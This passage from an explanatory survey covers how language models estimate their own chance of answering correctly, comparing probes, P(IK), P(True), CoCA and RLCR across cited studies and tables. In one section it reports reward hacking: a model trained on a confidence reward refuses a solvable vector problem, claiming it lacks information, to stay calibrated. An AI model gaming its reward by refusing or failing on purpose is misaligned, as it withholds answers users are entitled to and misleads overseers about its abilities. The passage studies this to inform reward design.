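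Li and colleagues applied CoCA to three sizes of Qwen2.5 and trained them only on maths problems with answers that a program could check. They tested the models on maths, programming and factual questions. These are the ECEs for the untrained model's stated confidence and for CoCA:

| Model | Maths | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.77 → 0.09 | 0.41 → 0.09 | 0.72 → 0.09 |
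| 3 billion | 0.54 → 0.09 | 0.30 → 0.28 | 0.66 → 0.14 |
| 7 billion | 0.52 → 0.10 | 0.22 → 0.16 | 0.58 → 0.26 |

Discrimination also improved, so the models did more than lower their confidence across the board. On maths, the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82 for the smallest model, from 0.54 to 0.88 for the middle one and from 0.61 to 0.71 for the largest. Accuracy mostly matched the untrained models closely or improved, although the smallest model's score on programming fell from 55% to 47%. The model states its confidence in about ten tokens, before it starts to answer.

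For the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on maths averaged an AUROC of 0.84 on maths, against 0.71 for CoCA. These averages weight four test sets equally, though one has only 30 competition problems. CoCA's model got one of those 30 right, so its AUROC of 0.40 there depends on where that problem fell in the ranking. On the other three sets, CoCA averaged 0.82 and the probe 0.79.

CoCA's results may depend on the details of training. The simplified version that Finlay and colleagues tried, on a different model and other maths problems, discriminated barely better than chance. When Li and colleagues applied both rewards to the entire response instead of keeping them separate, discrimination fell from 0.74 to 0.52 on programming but hardly changed on maths (0.73 to 0.74).

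The order of training matters as well. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model first on accuracy alone and then on confidence alone. During the second stage, the confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. One problem asked which x makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel. The problem includes everything needed to find the answer, −2, but the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and wrote, "I need more context and information to provide a proper answer."

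This behaviour, known as reward hacking, follows from how the reward works. Predicting one's success rate on a hard problem is difficult, and any error lowers the reward. If the model refuses to answer, its success rate is always zero, so it can get almost the best possible reward by stating a confidence near zero, which makes it very well calibrated but useless. CoCA prevents this by rewarding right answers throughout, so refusing always loses some reward.

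### Tasks unlike the training data

A question-only judge that does well on the kind of question it was trained on may do badly on others. Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of P(IK) only on trivia and another on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. Neither version trained on GSM8K. In each cell, the first figure is for the trivia-only version and the second for the version trained on four tasks:

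| Test task | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 0.606 → 0.853 | 0.431 → 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 → 0.752 | 0.200 → 0.121 |
| Python functions | 0.687 → 0.881 | 0.164 → 0.109 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 → 0.987 | 0.194 → 0.042 |

The trivia-only version gave uniformly low scores on LAMBADA. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 0.5. On arithmetic, it ranked the questions very well but its probabilities were poor. That is why training improved its Brier score so much, while its AUROC had little room to rise. Where the ranking is sound, a small set of marked questions from the new task may be enough to correct the probabilities. This correction would not help much on LAMBADA, because rescaling scores does not change their order.

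Broader training helped on GSM8K too, but the version trained on four tasks was overconfident on these problems, while the trivia-only version was mostly underconfident.

Mathematics was also where the probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues failed. They suggest that being right about facts and about arithmetic correspond to different directions in a model's activations. Li and colleagues' results support the idea that the signal for mathematics exists but is different, because their probes, which trained on maths problems, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77 on GSM8K. The comparison isn't exact, because their probes were small neural networks and their models had extra training in maths. The two groups also measured different abilities. With no special prompt for reasoning, none of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested got more than 44% of GSM8K right. One of those models, Qwen2.5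 7B, got 89% when Li and colleagues told it to reason step by step. There is no reason to expect a question-only judge that has learned to predict one of these success rates to be accurate about the other.

CoCA transferred better than the probes and text-only classifiers in most of Li and colleagues' tests. After training on maths, CoCA had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73 on programming and factual questions across the three models, compared with 0.55 to 0.64 for the probes and classifiers. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 77% of the programming problems, but its probe had an ECE of 0.71 on them, so the probe must have given most of them a probability close to zero. A Llama model trained on maths and a Qwen model trained on programming gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.76 on subjects they had not trained on.

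Even so, CoCA's probabilities were often too high on unfamiliar subjects. On SimpleQA, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 4% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.18. That is far better than its 0.67 before training, but always stating a confidence of 0.04 would have scored about 0.04.

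## Does the question-only judgment track knowledge or familiarity?

"On which street was Albert Einstein born?" is about someone very famous, but few texts mention the answer. A model that estimated its chance of answering correctly from how familiar the question looks would be far too confident here. People make this kind of mistake too, since seeing a cue beforehand can raise their feeling of knowing without helping them recall the target.

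A question-only score that predicts success might reflect any of three things:

- familiarity: the model has often met the names and words in the question
- general difficulty: most models get questions like this one right
- retrieval: this particular model can produce this particular answer

On an ordinary test set, questions about famous people tend to be easy, and models tend to get easy questions right. A high AUROC for the question-only judgment could therefore mean that it tracks the model's knowledge, its familiarity with the subject, or the question's difficulty. To separate these explanations, researchers have directly altered a model's sense of familiarity, compared the model's own signals with those of outside observers, and examined questions that one model gets right and a similar model gets wrong.

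### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features inside language models that respond to whether the model recognises a name. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a very long list. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and prompted two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for several facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and the researchers dropped the names in between. They then gave every feature a score:

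separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

The researchers found features for unknown names by reversing the subtraction. To avoid features that work only for, say, films, they chose those with the highest minimum score across the four types. The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. The features for unknown names were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

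The researchers then changed the features to see how the model's behaviour changed. They replaced the activations x at a token with x + αd, where d is the direction of a feature and α sets the strength. They did this in the chat version of the model, which sometimes declines to answer questions about people or things it does not recognise. With the feature for unknown names turned up, the smaller Gemma 2 refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers edited the model's parameters so that it could no longer write to the unknown-name feature's direction. Turning up the feature for known names reduced refusals slightly and led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. These interventions were strong, with changes about twice the size of the activations,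 but the researchers also tried ten random features for comparison. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

These features are about names, not individual facts. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of a name can't depend on the words that follow. In "When was the player LeBron James born?", the feature would have the same value at the end of the name if the last word were "baptised". Relying on this feature for a question-only judgment would lead to the Einstein mistake.

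Models seem to rely on familiarity to some extent. Ferrando and colleagues asked a model to answer yes or no to "Are you sure you know the…", followed by the type and name of a person or thing. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Turning up its feature for unknown names made it lean less towards "yes" for known names, and turning up its feature for known names made it lean slightly more towards "yes" for unknown ones.

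The same researchers looked for something closer to a judgment about the whole question. They read the activations just before the model began its reply, left out the refusals, and looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best one, in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it responds to statements that something is undisclosed or undecided, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". The feature seems to represent not knowing, but the right and wrong answers were about different names, so a feature that tracked how obscure each name was could also separate them.

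The names and nouns in a question carry much of the signal that probes use. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) stripped questions down to these words and found that they accounted for a substantial part of the ability to predict correctness on factual questions. The same was true of MATH, a set of competition problems, but not of school-level word problems, where stripping destroys the problem's structure, which matters there.

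Familiar wording, on the other hand, is a poor guide to whether a model will answer correctly. Li and colleagues, who developed CoCA, tested a score called question probability, which is the average probability the model assigns to each token of the question, given the tokens before it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.32 on maths, 0.47 on programming and 0.55 on factual questions. The maths figure is well below chance, so the model tended to get problems with more predictable wording wrong, although this figure is an average that includes very small competition sets. Li and colleagues conclude that the score reflects linguistic familiarity and not whether the model can solve the problem. The score is a crude measure of familiarity because ordinary words such as "on which" count for as much as the name in the question. The result makes it unlikely that predictable wording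 explains the success of question-only judges, but it does not rule out name recognition.

### Difficulty that other models share

If a question-only judge relies on general difficulty, an outsider should be able to do its job. Li and colleagues trained a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict, from the text of the question, whether a target model would answer correctly. They compared this outside assessor with a probe that reads the target's own activations. Both trained only on maths. The AUROCs were:

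| Target model | Judge | Maths | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Assessor | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| | Probe | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 3 billion | Assessor | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| | Probe | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 7 billion | Assessor | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| | Probe | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

For the two larger targets, access to the activations improved performance by about 0.01 on maths and 0.03 on factual questions. The assessor outperformed the probe on maths for the smallest target, but it started from the same Qwen model as that target, so the two were hardly independent.

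A separate, much smaller model can also predict a language model's errors well. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters to predict the errors of Llama 3 8B, which is about 350 times larger. Such an encoder can identify what a question is about but stores very little knowledge. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six question sets.

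Seo and colleagues traced this to shortcuts in the test sets. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Llama was mostly right in some subject areas and mostly wrong in others, so recognising the subject was nearly enough to predict whether it would answer correctly. Questions with two possible answers are easier to get right by guessing. Some answer keys are also incomplete, so a predictor can learn which kinds of question are marked unfairly. One key gives only "physics" as the field of Daniel Bernoulli, though he was also a mathematician.

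The shortcuts matter less once a test set controls for them. When the training and test questions in ParaRel came from different subject areas, the small encoder's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and that of a probe on Llama's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70. On HotpotQA, another factual dataset, removing the two-option questions left the encoder with 0.55 and the probe with 0.73. The probe's lead was larger on these harder tests, at 0.13 and 0.18. Seo and colleagues treat this lead as the model's awareness of its own knowledge, which assumes that the small encoder can extract as much information from a question as Llama can. But an encoder whose training included little about a film can't detect how obscure it is, while any large model could, so part of the lead may still reflect general difficulty.

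Prompt length is another shortcut, since longer programming problems tend to be harder. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested how much of a probe's success comes from length. He gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 444 programming tasks, of which it solved 40% at the first attempt, and trained a probe on its activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt. He then subtracted from each of the 2,560 activation values what a linear fit on prompt length predicted, and retrained the probe on the remainder. Its AUROC fell only to 0.842, so length accounts for a small part of the probe's success. However, the control did not remove the difference between the tasks' easy, medium and hard tiers.

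Controlling for question difficulty can leave much less of a probe's apparent signal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe of the model's activations with baselines that used only features of the prompt, including the question's broad category. The rate of correct answers ranged from 19.5% to 62.2% between categories. The probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline over all questions, but 2.5 points less accurately within the category of obscure questions. Both differences are within the noise. The activations did contain a signal for whether the model would refuse. The paper's explanation is that the model's own computation produces a refusal, so the activations must carry information about it, whereas correctness also depends on facts about the world.

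### Questions that only one model gets right

Two similar models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so a model that accurately predicts its own successes can also appear to predict the other's. The questions that only one of them answers correctly are more informative.

Kadavath and colleagues were already concerned that P(IK) might have learned "how hard is this question in general?" They took two models, A and B, with 12 billion parameters and the same design, but trained on different text. One had read a high-quality collection four times, and the other had read it once along with a larger, lower-quality collection from the web. The researchers trained each to give P(IK) on trivia, then picked out the test questions that only one of them answered correctly. The average P(IK) scores were:

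| | Only A was right (650 questions) | Only B was right (826 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| A's P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions it could answer itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have given higher scores to the same group of questions. The differences were only about 0.06, though, so most of what the models had learned about predicting P(IK) was common to both.

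In a second experiment, the researchers trained each model to predict the other's successes as well as its own. For B's successes, the AUROC was 0.872 for the judge built from B and 0.846 for the one built from A. For A's successes, it was 0.863 for both judges. Building the judge from the model being predicted therefore helped a little for B and not at all for A.

Ashuach and colleagues repeated the comparison with three newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained probes on each model's activations at the end of the question to predict whether that model and each of the other two would answer correctly. On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its correctness better than the other models' activations did. Gemma's activations had a slight advantage in predicting its own correctness on factual questions,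 but they were also usually the best at predicting the other models' correctness, so they may be more informative in general.

Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. On factual questions where they disagreed, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the best outside model's did in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage was small: after the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model as another possible outside model, the original three models' gains in AUROC were between 0.015 and 0.034 averaged over layers, and some were no longer statistically significant. At the best layer, the gains were between 0.03 and 0.08. On maths, a model's own activations had no advantage even where the models disagreed, and on one set of word problems the outside models' activations did better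 at most layers.

Testing only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because it was trained on all the questions, where one model's success usually predicts the other's. The result is good evidence that activations contain something specific to the model, but it overstates how much this helps on ordinary questions, where the advantage was close to zero.

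On this evidence, a probe or value head that reads only the question mainly predicts which questions similar models would also find hard. What its own model can recall contributes a little to the prediction. Such a predictor may be good enough to flag likely errors on a familiar kind of question, but it is much less useful for choosing between two models of similar strength, because the choice matters only on questions where they differ.

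### Recall may start before the answer does

A probe that reads activations at the end of the question may be detecting retrieval as it happens rather than predicting it. A model computes the first token of its answer from its activations at the last token of the prompt. If the answer is a name or a date, much of the recall happens there, in the same layers that the probe reads.

Ferrando and colleagues traced some of this process. When Gemma 2 processes a prompt about a film or a player, early layers gather the name into its last token. Later attention heads, which copy information between tokens, then carry facts about the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. The advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions is consistent with this, because it was absent in the early layers, became reliable about 25–40% of the way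 through the model and grew from there. They suggest that the advantage reflects gradual memory retrieval, but they did not intervene to test this.

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) found that a model's eventual choice can be predicted from its activations before it writes anything. Llama 3.1 8B answered multiple-choice questions by writing an explanation and then choosing. When asked whether osteoclasts deposit bone or resorb it, the model began, "Osteoclasts are cells that…", which fits either option. Yet a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt predicted the final choice better than chance on all eight question sets, and 88% of the time on one of them. Probe accuracy was close to chance in the first quarter of the question and jumped towards the end. On 27 classification tasks, which also included judging sentiment and checking facts,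 the researchers skipped the explanation whenever the probe was confident enough. This reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

The same kind of probe was close to chance at predicting whether the model's choice would be wrong. So the activations were a good indication of which option the model would choose, but gave almost no indication of whether it was right. Ashok and May suggest that a probe cannot detect errors that the model itself cannot detect. Their evidence about recall is also limited, because the options were in the prompt and the model could compare them as it read.

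Seo and colleagues offer more direct evidence for open questions. They told Llama to answer in one word and, before it wrote anything, averaged the probabilities of its few most likely first tokens to get a score. On ParaRel questions from new subject areas, this score had an AUROC of 0.73, slightly better than the 0.70 of the probe, which used thousands of numbers as input. Without the one-word instruction, the score's AUROC was only 0.60. On the original questions, where shortcuts were available, the probe did much better, with an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.69 for the score. When the shortcuts are gone, the probabilities of the first tokens seem to be about as informative as everything the probe can find.

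This is close to Koriat's account of the feeling of knowing and has the same weakness, since a strong wrong candidate also raises the score.

Once an attempt has begun, a judgment can draw on information that the question cannot supply, even before there is an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested probes early in a model's reasoning, before it had committed to an answer. When the probes compared different questions, the activations added little to a baseline that included question difficulty. They could still distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question, where difficulty is identical.

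### How to separate partial retrieval from familiarity

An experiment could hold the name constant by asking many questions about each person, choosing people for whom the model gets some right and some wrong, and calculating the AUROC within each person. A score based only on the name's familiarity would get 0.5. But some facts are easier for every model, as Einstein's nationality is easier than the street he lived on. The experiment would also need questions on which models of similar strength disagree, so that a question's general difficulty doesn't help predict whether the model gets it right.

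Word order provides another check. In "Albert Einstein was born on which street?", the model reads the name before it can tell which fact is being asked for. A score taken at the name can reflect recognition and general knowledge about Einstein, but not whether the model knows the street. If the score separates answerable from unanswerable questions only after the last word, and does so better than another model's score, then partial retrieval is the likely reason.

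Researchers could also change familiarity and knowledge separately. They could train one copy of a model on many passages about a little-known person that leave out a certain fact, and another copy on the same passages with the fact included. A score based on familiarity would rise in both copies, but one that depended on retrieving the fact would rise only in the second. Kadavath and colleagues came close to this when they raised P(IK) by adding the article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, but the article both repeated the words of the question and supplied the answer. Adding the same article with every mention of Idaho removed would show how much of the rise came from the repeated words and how much from the answer.

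The hardest part of testing this is interfering with either recognition or retrieval without affecting the other. When Ferrando and colleagues turned up the feature for unknown names, later attention heads attended less to the name, even when the model knew it well. Recognition therefore helps to control retrieval, and an experiment that alters the recognition feature alters both. A cleaner test would block those attention heads and leave the recognition feature at its normal value. The question-only score would be tracking recognition if it stayed high while the model lost the ability to answer, and retrieval if it fell along with accuracy.

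## How can a model judge an answer it has given?

Once a model has answered, there is a specific answer to check, and the simplest check is to show it to the model and ask whether it is right. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 to obtain P(True). The procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers the question at temperature 1. Asked for the first American president, it might write "George Washington".
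2. A new prompt repeats the question, presents the answer as a proposed one, and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The researchers read the probability that the model gives to "(A)" as the next piece of text. That probability is P(True).

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" first tested whether models could judge answers from multiple-choice tests as true or false. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on these, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. The model's own answers were harder to judge. A wrong answer that a model has just produced is likely to be one it finds plausible, and the prompt doesn't identify who wrote the answer. Models of all sizes were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them.

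The first version of the prompt had six general examples and none from the task itself. With it, the largest model's scores separated right answers from wrong ones quite clearly but were poor as probabilities. They were typically close to 0.5, and on arithmetic nearly every answer scored above 0.5, right or wrong. Putting twenty examples from the same task in the prompt made the scores reasonably well calibrated but improved the separation much less. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size.

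### Showing the model its other answers

Kadavath and colleagues then had the model answer each question five times, and listed all the answers in the prompt before asking whether one of them was true. In one example from their prompt, the question is who the third American president was. The list contains Thomas Jefferson three times, and James Monroe and George Washington once each. The proposed answer is Monroe, which is marked false. Adding such lists improved P(True) significantly on trivia, arithmetic and filling in missing words. It helped less with programming and school maths problems, where each answer is a whole program or worked solution.

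The improvement may occur because comparing answers is easier than judging one alone. The same models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they could see every option. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell, and the models chose the new option too rarely. To choose it correctly, a model has to decide that each of the other options is wrong, and comparing them with each other doesn't help.

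The list may also help because it shows how often the model gives each answer. In the all-purpose prompt, the proposed answer appears three times among the five in the list when the example is marked true, and once when it is marked false, with three examples of each kind. A model could learn from this prompt to approve repeated answers without comparing any facts, so some of the gain may come from counting. Five programs that solve the same problem will rarely be identical, which would make counting harder and may explain why long answers benefited less.

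Models may also be suggestible. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) proposes that a model tends to accept a claim it knows little about, and reports more of this on claims that models often get wrong. Its remedy is to have the model write several rival answers, rate each one separately, and divide the rating of the chosen answer by the total:

adjusted confidence = rating of the answer ÷ sum of the ratings of all the candidates

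In the Volvo B58 example, the model gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 0.980 probability of being true. If these were the only candidates, the adjustment would give each 0.5, which much better reflects that the model couldn't tell which was right. The adjustment assumes that only one candidate is right. If the list also included "Volvo", which is correct too, each right answer would lower the confidence assigned to the other.

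A single prompt can also make a model consider alternative answers. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares two kinds of prompt. One asks for an answer and a single number, which lets the model focus on the answer it already prefers. The other asks for probabilities that add up to 1 across several candidates, so the model has to divide the probability among them. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* likewise reports that asking for a full distribution leads to more careful confidence estimates.

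### Stated confidence and answer-token probability

The most common way to get a confidence judgment from a commercial model is still to ask for an answer and a number together, because this needs only text output. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used this method in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* to test twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, on competition maths, medical questions and SimpleQA. They found that even the strongest models were prone to severe overconfidence. Asking for several candidate answers and rescaling the probabilities afterwards both helped.

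Their score shows why a few very confident errors matter so much. They imagine a system that answers only if the model's confidence s is at least a threshold t. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −t/(1 − t), and a withheld one scores 0. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer scores s and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s). A wrong answer given with 0.6 confidence therefore scores −0.32, and one given with 0.99 confidence scores −3.6, which cancels out more than three right answers at the same confidence.

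A researcher who can see a model's token probabilities doesn't need to ask it to state its confidence as a number. Suppose a model writes "Perry Mason" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98. Their product, 0.49, is the probability of the whole answer. Products shrink as answers get longer, so many studies use the geometric mean instead, which for two tokens is the square root of the product, here 0.70. Kadavath and colleagues similarly averaged over tokens because harder programming problems need longer answers, so a total would partly measure length.

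Both figures give the probability of a particular wording. A model that is certain about the first president may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so neither wording gets a high probability. Reasoning causes the opposite problem. If the model has already reached an answer in its chain of thought, it will almost certainly repeat that answer at the end, so the answer's tokens will have high probabilities whether or not the reasoning was sound.

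The text that comes before the answer matters too. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which made 20 combinations. Each model gave a short answer and a probability in response to one prompt. The researchers kept that answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed, and calculated the geometric mean of its token probabilities after different prompts. The average AUROCs were:

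| What the model saw before the answer | AUROC of the token score |
|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" | 0.57 |
| The same, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.55 |
| A request for a short guess only | 0.72 |
| A request for a guess and a probability | 0.76 |

The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 throughout, which was higher than the token score's in the first two rows and lower in the last two. Most of the change in the token score's AUROC came from the instruction. Given only the question, a chat model might well start with a full sentence, so a short answer would get a low probability whether it was right or wrong. Kim and Kang did not test this explanation.

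The average token score rose from 0.15 with the first prompt to 0.73 with the last. The score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question, and above the accuracy in all 20 with the prompt that had produced the answer. Which prompt gives the better-calibrated score therefore depends on how hard the questions are. The prompt that had produced the answer gave better calibration in eight of the ten combinations where accuracy was above 50%, and in none of those where accuracy was lower.

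These changes can reverse a study's conclusion. In 8 of the 20 combinations, switching between the bare question and the original prompt changed whether token scores or stated confidence had the better AUROC, counting only reversals too large to be noise. The method with the better ECE also changed in 8 combinations. How strictly the researchers marked the answers mattered too, but only in some conditions. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer changed the difference in ECE between the two methods by 0.18 with the bare question and by less than 0.01 with the original prompt. When the models chose from lettered options instead of writing an answer, neither method overtook the other on AUROC.

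Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is a neutral baseline. If a model scores its own answer to decide whether to give it, they advise measuring the token score under the prompt that produced the answer. A threshold chosen under one prompt may be useless under another. Their evidence comes from short English answers given without reasoning, though the effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

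Another weakness of stated confidence is that it may hardly depend on the answer. When Kim and Kang replaced the model's own answer with a reference answer, the reference answer received on average only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The two received the same confidence in 46% of the pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. Wording had a larger effect. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted form of a right answer with the reference form raised confidence by 0.114.

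### How training affects the judgment

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, used a shorter version of P(True) that needs no examples. After the model answers, a follow-up message asks whether the answer is correct and tells it to reply only yes or no. The researchers look at the probabilities for the first token of the reply and calculate:

confidence = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

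If "Yes" has a probability of 0.3, "No" has 0.1 and other words share the rest, the confidence is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. On TriviaQA, dividing by the sum raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 4B from 0.52 to 0.78, but it made almost no difference for GLM-4 9B, whose raw probability for "Yes" worked about as well on its own.

Five open models had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on TriviaQA with this method, but ECEs of 0.18 to 0.41. The results for Qwen3 4B show why. The order of its scores was informative, but the probabilities were nearly all 0 or 1. When its answers were sorted by confidence and split into ten equal groups, the average confidence in the bottom two groups was almost exactly 0, although 17% and 21% of the answers were right. In each of the top six groups it rounded to 1.000, although the share of right answers rose from 45% in the lowest of the six to 94% in the highest.

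Xie and colleagues blame reinforcement learning, usually the last stage of training. Suppose that 70% of the answers that look alike to the model are right. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, uses the same cross-entropy penalty as P(IK), so it pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 0.7. Reinforcement learning might give a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. A model that replies "Yes" 70% of the time then gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always replies "Yes" gets 0.7. This reward therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 1.

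To test this, they trained Qwen3 4B further in three ways on the same data, which included practice at judging answers. One was supervised fine-tuning. Another was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and the third was DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The average in the table covers seven tasks, four of which are classification tasks where the score is the probability of the chosen label:

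| Further training | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: ECE | Average: AUROC | Average: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.829 | 0.255 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 0.908 | 0.050 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 0.869 | 0.191 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 0.851 | 0.172 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning was clearly best. GRPO and DPO both lowered the ECE, and only DPO lowered the average AUROC, although Xie and colleagues write that both methods "degraded confidence reliability". They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, but that can't explain the result on TriviaQA, where accuracy went from 54.2% to 54.4% with GRPO and fell to 53.3% with DPO. Qwen3 had already been through GRPO before the experiment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that supervised training can repair calibration after reinforcement learning, at least on the kinds of task it covers, but weak evidence about how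 much harm the original reinforcement learning did.

Raising a model's temperature sometimes fixes poor calibration with much less work. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that raising the temperature to 2.5, which makes extreme probabilities more moderate, largely fixed this on three test sets.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

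Reinforcement learning can also reward the confidence itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of how uncertain it is, and states a confidence q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Under RLCR, a correct answer with a confidence q of 0.9 scores 0.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence scores −0.81. CoCA also uses a squared penalty, but it compares the confidence stated before answering with the success rate of a group of responses. RLCR compares q with whether the individual answer is correct.

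The c at the start of the formula prevents the kind of reward hacking that CoCA also guards against, in which a model answers wrongly on purpose and states a confidence of 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the penalty is lowest on average when q = p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². A deliberately wrong answer gets 0, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success gets 0.09 on average, so the model maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

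This would not work with every proper score. Under the logarithmic score, which Xie and colleagues' supervised training in effect uses, the same 30% attempt would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31. Any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn less than a deliberate error. Damani and colleagues show that a similar reward can be built from any bounded proper score, such as the squared one.

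They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two that were needed to answer it. For comparison, they trained another copy on accuracy alone and tried four ways of judging its answers: its stated confidence, the average probability of its answer's tokens, a probe, and a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained as a classifier. They also tested everything on six other sets of questions:

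| Judge | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, accuracy training only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained on accuracy alone got 63% of HotpotQA right and had an ECE of 0.37, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100% nearly every time. RLCR corrected this with little loss of accuracy (62%). Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.24 from always stating a confidence of 0.62. On the other sets of questions, RLCR did much better than the other judges, although its ECE of 0.21 was still high.

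Answer-token probability had the best AUROC on HotpotQA, so it was useful for ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct. Damani and colleagues dismiss it because the model commits to an answer while reasoning, which inflates the probability and makes it poorly calibrated. After the model was trained on maths, the AUROC on maths problems was only 0.52, close to chance.

The probe's poor performance is only weak evidence against probes in general. It was a linear probe on the model's final-layer activations, and question-only probes usually worked best at an earlier layer. Gekhman and colleagues' probe, which also used activations for a proposed answer, could identify correct answers that the model almost never gave.

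On maths, the separate classifier ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, though both had an ECE of 0.10. RLCR matched the classifier's AUROC when the model was first trained on 500 written examples of analysing uncertainty, but its accuracy on other subjects was then 44%, against 51% without the examples. RLCR also did not make the model's confidence fully consistent. When the model gave conflicting answers to the same question, its average confidences in them added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but to more than 1 on less familiar questions.

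### What a low score leaves open

Even a perfect P(True) is only the probability that one particular answer is correct, which can differ from how often the model answers the question correctly. In the example of the third president, P(True) for "James Monroe" should be close to 0, but three of the five answers in the list are Jefferson, so the model would be right about 60% of the time if asked again.

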